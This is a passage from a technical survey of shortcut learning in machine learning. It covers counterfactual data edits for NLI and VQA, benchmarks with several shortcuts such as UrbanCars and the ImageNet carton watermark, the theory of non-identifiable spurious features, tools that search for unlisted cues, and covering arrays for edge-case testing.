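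On SNLI, the edits weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut from the previous section. A model given only hypotheses scored 69.0% after training on 500,000 unedited pairs and 44.0% after training on the edited collection. Always giving the most common label scores 34.7%. Part of the drop came from the smaller training set, since the edited collection has only about 8,300 training pairs (1,666 originals and their edits). The model scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 unedited pairs, so the edits account for about 16 of the 25 points.

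The shortcut fails because the original pair and the two pairs with edited premises have the same hypothesis but three different labels. A model that ignores the premise can label at most one of the three pairs correctly.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent when it saw both sentences:

| Training data | Unedited pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 unedited pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
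| 8,300 unedited pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 pairs, originals and edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 unedited pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

With training sets of equal size, training on the edits raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it on ordinary pairs by about four. Training on the 500,000 unedited pairs gave the best results on everything except edited premises. The results in the two right-hand columns are also biased toward the edited training set, because workers wrote its edits and the test edits under the same instructions.

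### One question, two photographs

Editing a photograph convincingly is harder than editing a sentence, but people can look for a second photograph instead. In visual question answering, a model answers questions about images. A model could do well on VQA, the first large dataset for this task, without using the images. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and always answering "yes" scored 87% on questions that began "Do you see a".

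*VQA 2.0* pairs each question with two similar images for which the answers differ. To build it, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (*Making the V in VQA Matter*, 2016) showed workers each question with the 24 photographs most similar to the original image. The workers chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already paired clipart scenes in this way for yes-or-no questions.

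For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable image among the 24. Some of these questions were about objects too small to affect which images counted as similar, and others were about rare situations, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common new answer was the same as the old one.

A model that saw only the question scored 48.2% on the original dataset and 41.4% on the balanced one, or 43.0% after retraining on balanced data. Always answering "yes" scored 24.0% on the balanced dataset, so the pairing removed only some of the bias. The best model that also saw the image fell from 60.4% to 54.2% and recovered to 59.1% after retraining, partly because the balanced training set was twice as large. Goyal and colleagues also counted how often another model gave the same answer for both images of a pair. Retraining reduced this from 59.9% to 49.4%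 of pairs, which is still far too many because the two images have different correct answers.

### Edited and unedited data at equal size

The inference results above don't show whether the edits help on unedited pairs from a different source. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this on MultiNLI, which draws its premises from ten sources of text. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 1,700 originals, on all 8,300 originals and edits, and on random samples of 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs.

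Adding the edited pairs to the originals raised accuracy on MultiNLI, but adding the same number of unedited pairs raised it at least as much. Earlier research suggests that writing a new pair takes a worker about as long as editing one. If so, the edited pairs have no obvious advantage as training data for this task.

One likely reason is that edits add little variety. The edited collection has five times as many pairs as the original set but only about twice as many distinct four-word sequences (42,500 compared with 21,500). The unedited sample of the same size has 60,200.

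Models trained with the edits also did worse on one of the tests than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. This test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning.

Huang and colleagues still consider edits useful in test sets, where experts can target particular weaknesses. Writing 1,000 such test examples takes an expert 17 to 50 hours.

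### Why partial edits can backfire

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor can turn the hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, number words appear equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore them, just as it learns to ignore "sports" in a film review.

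They make the argument precise with a linear model. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every feature is a noisy copy of it with strength μ:

$$x = y\mu + \text{noise}$$

Some features are intended and some are spurious. Nothing in the original data distinguishes the two kinds, so a classifier that fits a weighted sum by least squares uses both. An ideal edit flips the label, moves every intended feature to the typical value for the new label, and leaves the spurious features alone:

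$$x_{\text{intended}} \to x_{\text{intended}} - 2y\mu_{\text{intended}} \qquad x_{\text{spurious}} \to x_{\text{spurious}} \qquad y \to -y$$

In the original examples, the product of a spurious feature and the label averages μ. In the edited examples it averages −μ, because the label has changed and the feature hasn't. These averages cancel in the combined data, so the spurious feature gets a weight of zero. The intended features agree with the label in both halves, so they keep their weight.

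If editors change only some of the intended features, the same cancellation gives the others a weight of zero, because an intended feature that nobody edits looks exactly like a spurious one. The classifier then loses part of the evidence it should be using, along with the shortcut.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on *m*, the share of the intended signal that the edits cover. Joshi and He assume that the intended features together are as strong as the spurious ones, and that both are as strong as the noise. They measure error as the average squared difference from the output of an ideal classifier, on data where the spurious features carry no information. Working through the model with these assumptions gives:

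$$\text{error with edits} = \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)} \qquad\qquad \text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}$$

Edits that cover a fifth of the signal produce an error of 0.33, twice the error with no edits. By this calculation, edits start to help once they cover half of the signal. Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.77. With either threshold, editing a small part of the signal is worse than not editing.

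They then tested the idea on the edited SNLI data, sorting the edits into six types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on edits of every type. The first row is for training on 1,400 unedited pairs. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase swap | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
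| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about four points but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase swaps transferred better, probably because replacing a phrase can involve several of the other types of edit.

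Results were more favourable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where training with word swaps beat training on unedited data on all five types tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, so the model still had plenty of unedited questions to learn from.

When Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of SNLI examples fixed at 1,400, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. Adding more edits from the existing collection had less effect. Those edits beat unedited data only below about 2,000 examples, presumably because further edits mostly repeated the same few changes.

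The benefit also depended on how much text the model was pretrained on. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI with edits and 59.7% without, a negligible difference. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. If that pattern continues, edits like these would help today's much larger models even less.

Editors' habits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. In the original data, most hypotheses with a negation word such as "not" were contradictions, and adding the edits increased that proportion. This fits Huang and colleagues' results on negation. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited pairs and 55.7% after training with edits. The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and a hypothesis that repeats most of the premise's words.

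### How often an edit should flip the label

Gardner and colleagues extended their analysis of competency problems to edited data. As before, *r* is the rate at which the people who built the original dataset rejected examples that paired a word with the unwelcome label. Two more quantities describe the edits for each word *i*:

- *s*, the *edit sensitivity*, is the chance that an edit changed the label, given that the edited text contains the word.
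- *e* is the chance that the edit added the word, given that the edited text contains it.

Their Proposition 1 gives the condition for the word to be uninformative in the edited set, where *y′* is the new label and *x′* the new text:

$$p_e(y' \mid x'_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{if and only if} \quad r_i = 0 \;\text{ or }\; s_i = \tfrac{1}{2} \;\text{ or }\; e_i = 1$$

The three conditions correspond to starting with unbiased data, flipping the label in half of the edits, and adding the word to every text that lacks it. Unbiased data would need no correction, and adding every missing word to every text would produce nonsense, so in practice edits should change the label about half the time.

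The word in the following example has a rejection rate of 0.5, and editors neither add nor remove it. The middle column follows from the formula in the proof. The right-hand column is the average of the edited set and an equally large set of originals.

| Share of edits that flip the label | Word's link to the positive label, edits alone | Edits and originals together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
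| Half | 50% | 58% |
| All | 33% | 50% |

The proposition covers only the middle column. If the originals stay in the training set, every edit has to flip the label to balance a word that editors leave alone. Kaushik and colleagues did this with their film reviews. But words that editors insert, such as "great", aren't balanced this way, because editors add them mainly to make a review positive.

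The proof also assumes that the features, the chances of editing them and their edit sensitivities are all independent. An editor who makes reviews negative by inserting "not" violates this assumption by changing the word and the label together, which can introduce a bias into a dataset that had none. Gardner and colleagues say that human edits of language cannot realistically meet the assumption. They treat the result as a guideline that dataset builders should flip the label about half of the time, avoid tying the flip to particular words, and keep testing the edited data for skewed words.

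They compared two existing sets of edits, looking only at the edited examples. For BoolQ, the median edit sensitivity was 0.43. Many words in the original questions were skewed towards "yes", but almost none in the edited questions were skewed by more than chance would explain. For IMDb, every edit flipped the label, so the edit sensitivity was 1.0, and the edited reviews showed no visible improvement over the originals. These results agree with the proposition, but two datasets are a weak test, and the tasks also differ in other ways.

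### Edits written by machines

A machine can write thousands of edits cheaply, and its edits need not reflect the habits of a particular group of workers. Early automatic methods mostly deleted words or replaced them with their opposites, which sometimes left the sentiment unchanged or the sentence ungrammatical. Two methods from 2022 used language models to make more varied changes.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to rewrite whole sentences. A program picked out the things a review sentence mentions, such as the plot or a character. A version of GPT-2 trained only on text with the opposite sentiment then wrote a new sentence that had to mention the same things. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy, in percent, when trained with these rewrites and with human edits, at equal training size. The expert edits are a separate test set of altered film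 reviews.

| Test set | No edits | Machine rewrites | Human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert edits | 86.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 90.4 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.5 |
| Twitter posts | 77.9 | 78.7 | 80.3 |

The rewrites helped most on edited examples, as human edits do, and made little difference on other text. When Howard and colleagues increased the number of rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489, accuracy kept rising on the expert edits but levelled off on Amazon reviews. Only about half of the 50 rewrites checked had changed the sentiment, so many of the new labels were probably wrong. Rewrites that stayed fairly close to the original worked better than looser ones, but very small edits did not work best.

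Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, designed a method for any classification task:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each example it classifies correctly, find the words that most affect its answer.
3. Remove those words and have a language model fill the gaps to fit a different label.
4. Keep the result if the classifier agrees with the new label.

The program took a pair in which men ride bicycles in a line and produced a neutral hypothesis, that the men are professionals, and a contradictory one, that they are riding horses. Wen and colleagues report consistent gains on data from other sources, with results similar to or better than those from human edits.

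One weakness of the method is that it uses a classifier trained on the biased data to choose the words and approve the results. Wen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by using only examples the classifier gets right. But a shortcut also gives the right answer on most examples, so a correct answer doesn't show that the classifier relied on the right words. The words it chose matched those marked by people only moderately, with a score of 0.46 where 1 is perfect agreement.

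More recent methods use a large language model to make the edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts the model to keep the hypothesis fixed and change the premise as little as possible to make a chosen label correct. This targets the hypothesis-only shortcut, as the human premise edits do, but Huang and colleagues linked the same requirement for minimal changes to the lack of variety in human edits. *SALAD* (2025) tells the language model which words to target. For natural language inference, it turns entailments into contradictions and vice versa, but leaves out the neutral label.

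Work on these methods hasn't yet shown that machine-written edits avoid the problem that Joshi and He identified. A language model can make many kinds of change, but it also tends to repeat certain patterns. In SNLI, labels could be predicted from the hypothesis alone more often when GPT-4 wrote the hypotheses than when workers did. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that machine-written edits generally made topic classifiers more robust in every language tested. But the test set consisted of human edits, and training on human edits also gave good results on edited examples, so doing well on this test doesn't show that the problem has been avoided.

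A more convincing test would follow Huang and colleagues by comparing machine edits with the same number of ordinary training examples and evaluating the models on unedited text from a new source. Even basic evidence is scarce for large language models, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that fine-tuning them on counterfactual edits has received little attention.

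## Correlations that the designer did not list

Most of the methods in the previous sections need someone to name the misleading feature first. Real datasets contain many such features, and a network that can no longer use one of them may rely more on the others. Developers can search for features they missed, but the training examples alone don't show which correlations are spurious, so every search depends on some outside knowledge.

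### Two shortcuts in the same images

Waterbirds and most similar benchmarks contain one deliberate shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car in the middle, and the two shortcuts are the background and another object to the right of the car. The network has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country backgrounds are forest, field or desert roads, and country objects are farm animals.

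In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is 20 of the 8,000 images.

A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way scored 97.6% on test images weighted to match the training proportions. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading and 11.2 points lower when only the object was, because the other cue largely compensated. When both were misleading, accuracy was 69.2 points lower.

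Li and colleagues then applied several balancing methods, using labels for one shortcut or both. The table gives in-distribution accuracy in percent, then the change in percentage points when one or both cues are misleading. The first row differs slightly from the figures above because the researchers used only object labels to decide when to stop training.

| Method and available labels | In distribution | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
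|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group-robust optimisation, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, object labels | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Subsampling, both labels | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Group-robust optimisation, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
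| Last-layer retraining, both labels | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Subsampling on object labels removed the object shortcut but roughly quadrupled the loss from a misleading background. Conversely, subsampling on background labels increased the loss from a misleading object from 11.3 to 36.4 points.

Labels for both shortcuts largely prevented this, but the smallest of the eight groups has only ten images, so subsampling keeps just 80 images in total, and its in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%. Each shortcut added to the list would double the number of groups and make the smallest one smaller.

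Some methods guess which examples are counterexamples so that they don't need shortcut labels. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then gives extra weight to the images it got wrong. On UrbanCars, the result depended on the length of that first training run. After one pass through the data, the first network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. Its mistakes were therefore mostly images with a misleading background, and giving them more weight reduced the background loss to 8.1 points but raised the object loss to 13.3. After a second pass, the answers matched each cue about 71% of the time, and giving more weight to those mistakes reduced the object loss to 5.3 points but raised the background loss to 23.3.

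### Why removing one cue exposes another

Subsampling on object labels leaves 800 images in which the object no longer predicts the type of car, but the background still matches the type of car 95% of the time. Training on these images therefore still encourages the network to rely on the background, and the object no longer helps it classify the car when the background is misleading.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out this second effect for a simplified linear model. Each cue adds a vote for or against the correct label. The size of the vote depends on *p*, the share of training examples in which the cue matches the label:

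$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The model classifies an image correctly if the votes add up to more than zero. Suppose that the car's shape matches the label in 90% of training images, which gives it a vote of 2.2. The background and the object each match the label in 95%, so each gets a vote of 2.9. The table shows the totals for new images in which the shape points to the correct answer.

| Misleading cues | Network uses both cues | Object neutralised | Both neutralised |
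|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Background | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Object | 2.2 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Both | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

When only the background is misleading, the object's contribution happens to cancel the background's, and the shape determines the prediction. Neutralising the object removes its contribution, so the background outweighs the shape. The total for the worst case still rises, from −3.7 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model, neutralising more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on other groups.

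The UrbanCars results fit this account. Subsampling on object labels raised accuracy from 28.8% to 30.7% on images where both cues were misleading, but lowered it from 82.2% to 32.9% on images where only the background was misleading. The training data contains 19 times as many images of the second kind as of the first. A developer who tracked only the worst case would have seen a small improvement. These accuracies were calculated by subtracting the drops in accuracy from the in-distribution accuracies.

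In this model, a designer also doesn't have to neutralise every shortcut, as long as the intended feature outweighs all the remaining ones together. If the car's shape matched the label in 96% of training images, its vote would be 3.2, and neutralising either cue would be enough. But the designer can't include unlisted cues when adding up the votes.

Alavi found similar effects in deep networks. One test used photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Neutralising both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A harsher test involved telling cats from dogs in images with eight artificial shortcuts. Neutralising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where the only misleading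 shortcuts were among the other four.

In a version with four shortcuts, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on groups that the theory predicted would be unaffected, mostly because the animal itself was hard to recognise and the shortcuts had been helping. The proofs assume that the cues are independent once the label is fixed, which real cues seldom are. Alavi used AI assistants to develop the theory and draft the proofs, and another model to review them, so they deserve an independent check.

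How several shortcuts interact in large models is still unclear. *MiMu* (2025), which describes a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, leaves this question to future work. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that the usual evaluation checks only whether a model avoids known shortcuts, so it misses unknown ones, just as the remedy does.

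### A watermark on cardboard boxes

The shortcuts in UrbanCars are artificial, but Li and colleagues also found one that nobody had listed in ImageNet, which researchers had been using for more than a decade. Many training images of the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. A ResNet-50 recognised 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

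Maps of the regions that influence a network's answer had not made the problem obvious, possibly because the watermark overlaps the carton. To test for it, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set in which every image has a translucent watermark of the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times. ResNet-50's overall accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7.

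Training on far more data reduced the effect without removing it. Versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. LAION, a web collection used to train some of them, also contains watermarked boxes. The effect depends on which characters the watermark uses. The English word "shortcut" lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by only 6.4 points, so the headline figures come from an unusually effective watermark.

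Remedies for other shortcuts did not remove the watermark. Adding images repainted in the style of Stylized ImageNet made a network less dependent on texture, but repainting preserves the outlines of the watermark's characters and sometimes makes them clearer. After this change, the gain on cartons from adding a watermark grew from 30 to 36 points. Replacing the backgrounds had the same effect, because the watermark is on the object and remains in the picture.

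This is weaker evidence than UrbanCars provides. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so six points correspond to only three carton images. The overall accuracy loss from watermarks barely changed, from 25.4 points to 25.9 with repainted images and 25.0 with new backgrounds. It is safer to conclude that these remedies did nothing about the watermark and may have made the network slightly more dependent on it.

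Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, handles several shortcuts at once. It creates a separate set of altered images for each shortcut, such as repainted images to counter reliance on texture and images with random watermarks to counter reliance on watermarks. The network uses the same early layers for every set but a different final layer for each, because an alteration that helps against one shortcut can interfere with another. Another classifier estimates which set a new image most resembles and weights the final layers accordingly.

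On UrbanCars, this method reduced the losses to 2.1 points for a misleading background, 2.7 for a misleading object and 5.9 for both, with an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. On ImageNet, it lowered the carton gain from 30 to 10 points and also reduced dependence on texture and background. The method doesn't require knowing which images contain which cue, but it does require knowing what types of shortcut exist and how to alter them. It therefore could not have been aimed at the watermark before anyone had noticed that cue.

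### Traces of the camera

Unlike watermarks, some cues are invisible to people. Stojnić and colleagues, whose JPEG compression experiments appeared in the first section, also studied cues of this kind. They took about 40 million LAION images that still had camera data attached, sorted the captions into 6,238 topics, and found that camera settings varied with the topic. For example, photographs of weddings tended to have different apertures from those of eyewear, and photographs of birds had different exposure times from those of kitchens.

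To find out whether networks use such links, the researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the association between topic and camera data was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier. They trained a network on each set, then had it find a photograph of the same subject taken with a different type of camera, such as a digital camera instead of a smartphone. The wrong candidates came either from the same type of camera as the original photograph or from another type. The type of camera used for the wrong candidates would make no difference to a network that ignored the camera, but it affected accuracy most after training on the set with the strongest association.

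Generated images may not avoid the problem. Networks trained on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion picked up traces of compression and resizing about as strongly as networks trained on ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its training photographs.

Fine detail can contain other hidden cues. Any image can be described as a sum of patterns that repeat at different rates, or frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to narrow stripes. Earlier researchers found that networks can use some of these frequencies as shortcuts, for instance by recognising a zebra from the spacing of its stripes. A network that relied only on that spacing might mistake a striped sofa for a zebra.

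Stojnić and colleagues added a layer to finished networks and trained it to hide the compression settings, which also made the networks less sensitive to resizing and to the type of camera. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, although the researchers say it contradicts them. Compression, resizing and camera traces all lie in fine pixel detail, so a change that suppresses one can suppress the rest. An object and its background are separate parts of an image, so hiding a cow leaves the field behind it unchanged.

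### Why the data alone cannot identify the shortcut

It would be convenient if an algorithm could examine a dataset and pick out the spurious features. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that this is impossible without further assumptions or information. Their example has two features, which can stand for the shape and colour of handwritten digits. In a dataset of 10,000 images with two equally common labels, the counts would be:

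| | Colour matches label | Colour doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape matches label** | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| **Shape doesn't match** | 2,125 | 375 |

Shape matches the label in 75% of the images and colour in 85%. Suppose the images come from two sources of equal size, and the intended feature is the one whose link to the label stays the same everywhere. At least two histories would produce exactly these counts:

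| | Shape matches, source 1 | Shape matches, source 2 | Colour matches, source 1 | Colour matches, source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| History B | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

In history A, shape is stable and colour is spurious, while in history B the reverse is true. An algorithm that receives only the pooled images gets the same data in both cases, and more images from the same two sources would not help it tell the two histories apart. If each image came with a note of its source, a simple comparison of the sources would show which feature is stable.

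Lin and colleagues proved that for any data produced by this kind of process, another process produces the same data but has different stable features. They built digit datasets for both histories and tested several methods on new images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The accuracies are in percent.

| Method | Knows the sources | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
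|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, which infers groups | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the stable feature only | Not needed | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL assumes that the feature a standard network relies on is the spurious one. This held in the first dataset but not in the second, where EIIL discarded the stable feature. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a rule that works equally well in every source, succeeded on both because it used the extra information.

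A search for unlisted shortcuts can still succeed under the theorem, but it needs information besides the images and labels. Lin and colleagues propose using information that is often already recorded with the data, such as the time or place of each observation. Their method uses it to split the data into groups so that the unstable correlations differ as much as possible between groups. In the stop-sign collection, knowing the country of each photograph wouldn't help if they all came from the United States, because no split by country could reveal that eight sides don't identify a stop sign in Japan.

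### Tools that search for unlisted cues

Several recent tools get their outside knowledge from language models, which can suggest cues that a designer might overlook. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, apply this to text classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model receives batches of training examples without labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
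2. The tool keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a second part.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern counts as a shortcut if this lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

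The last two steps distinguish correlations in the data from shortcuts in the model. On MultiNLI, the tool found the known links between labels and negation or shared words. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested at the end, and RoBERTa relied on six. RoBERTa did not use the patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used, although both trained on the same data. In a sentiment task, the tool found no pattern that the model relied on.

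The programs can also sort training examples into groups for last-layer retraining. Retraining with these groups raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap. On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, it reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy, the same as retraining with hand-labelled groups.

Rediscovering negation and word overlap is a fairly easy test, because a language model has probably seen papers about both. UNMASK can find only patterns that the language model suggests and that a one-line program can detect, which excludes sarcasm, for example. It also ignores rare patterns, and can exclude patterns that occur in most examples of a label because they may be part of the label's definition. A similar filter for images could discard the red octagon, which appears in nearly every photograph of an American stop sign.

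Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) use *SpurLens* to search for visual cues that affect how models answer questions about images. For each target object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear with it, such as a road. An object detector then ranks a large set of images by how clearly each cue is present. They ask the model whether it sees the target in the 50 or 100 highest-ranked images and in the same number of lowest-ranked ones, using three wordings of the question. The tool reports the cue for which the model's answers differ most between the two groups.

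The table gives average results on COCO, in percent.

| Model | Detects the object, with cue | Detects the object, without cue | Reports a missing object, with cue | Reports a missing object, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |

Another model, LLaVA, reported birds in pictures that showed only a bird feeder. Warning a model about its strongest cue didn't help much. For an earlier version of Qwen, the difference in detection on another dataset rose from 6.2 to 8.1 points after such a warning. The tests used fairly small models, so they don't show how much today's largest models share the problem.

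Reporting only the largest of many differences exaggerates its size, although Hosseini and colleagues found that the results exceeded a random baseline. The comparison also doesn't isolate the cue, as Ravuru and Srivastava object. A hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to recognise because of the lighting as well as the missing road.

SpurLens needs a large, varied set of images and a reliable record of which ones contain the target. Hosseini and colleagues designed it to find strong cues reliably rather than to find all of them. It drops suggested cues that a detector would struggle to find, such as sunlight, and parts of the target, such as a laptop's screen. Its list of candidates would never include camera traces. An earlier human-supervised method found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes, so finding none can reflect the limits of the tool.

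Alavi's tool compares captions of images that the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence with captions of images that it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, and an image editor then adds or removes each suspected cue to test whether the model's score changes. On UrbanCars, the tool identified both shortcuts. Retraining with the benchmark's own exact edits raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, while edits from an image generator raised it to 72.0%. On CelebA, the tool identified gender, but the generated edits did not improve the network.

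At first, Alavi's tool wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 irrelevant edits as shortcuts, because almost any large edit changes the score of an image that the model classifies very confidently. Comparing each edit with an irrelevant one of the same kind removed these false alarms.

Shortcuts can also make one another harder to detect. In the images with eight artificial shortcuts, removing one rarely changed the model's answer because the other seven were enough to keep it the same. A test that counted only changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the score found all eight. SpurLens counts yes-or-no answers, so it could miss a cue for the same reason.

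Varying everything that a designer can safely vary is sometimes easier than searching for what to vary. Alavi trained language models on sentence pairs rewritten in 12 ways that should leave the label unchanged. Training on all 12 kinds of rewrite gave 64.7% on HANS, compared with 62.8% for the rewrites that a mistake-driven search selected and 59.0% for standard training.

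## How many edge cases there are and what a sample misses

Varying everything at once, as Alavi did with 12 kinds of rewrite, is practical only when the list of things to vary is short. Each new item multiplies the number of combinations, and even a modest list for stop signs produces millions. A random sample of street photographs will miss many of these, though a team can estimate how much it has missed. The gaps matter less if the network can handle combinations it has never seen.

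### Twelve factors with four values each

Suppose the stop-sign team lists 12 things that can vary and allows each of them only four values:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, street lamps, headlights only |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Viewing angle | head-on, slight, steep, nearly edge-on |
| Distance | under 10 metres, 10–30, 30–60, over 60 |
| Damage | none, faded, bent, graffiti |
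| Occlusion | none, leaves, a vehicle, a sticker |
| Mounting | fixed post, hand-held pole, school bus, T-shirt |
| Person nearby | nobody, adult, child, road worker |
| Surroundings | city, suburb, open country, roadworks |
| Wording | STOP, ARRÊT, both, illegible |
| Tilt | upright, leaning, sideways, upside down |
| Camera | clean lens, wet lens, glare, motion blur |

A scene combines one value from each of the 12 rows, and each row has four values, so there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible scenes. Labelling one photograph of each, at ten seconds per photograph, would take one person about 23 years of full-time work. Adding a thirteenth factor with four values would raise the total to about 67 million scenes. Adding a fifth value to each of the original 12 factors instead would raise it to about 244 million.

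Some of these scenes make no sense, such as a hand-held sign with nobody nearby. Many others need no special handling, since a bent stop sign in the rain is still a stop sign. The hard scenes are those where the combination changes what the car should do. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes two scenes that both contain a stop sign, a pole and a person. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed pole, so the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds a loose pole, so the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains signs, poles and people, but it may not contain both of these arrangements.

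### Covering every pair

Software testers have a similar problem, because a program can have dozens of settings that interact. They often use a *covering array*, a short list of test cases in which every pair of values appears together at least once. NIST, the American standards institute, gives an example with four settings that have two values each. Trying every combination takes 16 tests, but five are enough to cover every pair. Here are the five rows with stop-sign factors instead of software settings:

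| Light | Damage | Mounting | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | None | Post | Clear |
| Day | Bent | Hand-held | Partly hidden |
| Night | None | Hand-held | Partly hidden |
| Night | Bent | Post | Partly hidden |
| Night | Bent | Hand-held | Clear |

For any two columns, all four combinations of their values appear somewhere in the table.

The reduction in the number of images is much larger with 12 factors. They form 66 pairs, each with 16 pairs of values, for a total of 1,056 pairs of values, and each image shows 66 of these. The team needs at least 16 images, and 26 are enough, because a known 26-row array covers every pair of values for 15 four-valued factors, and any 12 of its columns do the same for 12 factors. If the team picked scenes from the grid at random instead, it would still be missing one pair of values on average after 108 images.

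This works only if each failure depends on a small number of factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* bases that assumption on studies from 1999 to 2004, in which one or two settings caused most software failures. A two-factor fault might appear only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2, for example. NIST has never seen a failure that depended on more than six factors. Covering every combination of six factors would take at least 4⁶ = 4,096 stop-sign images, far more than 26 but a tiny fraction of 16.8 million.

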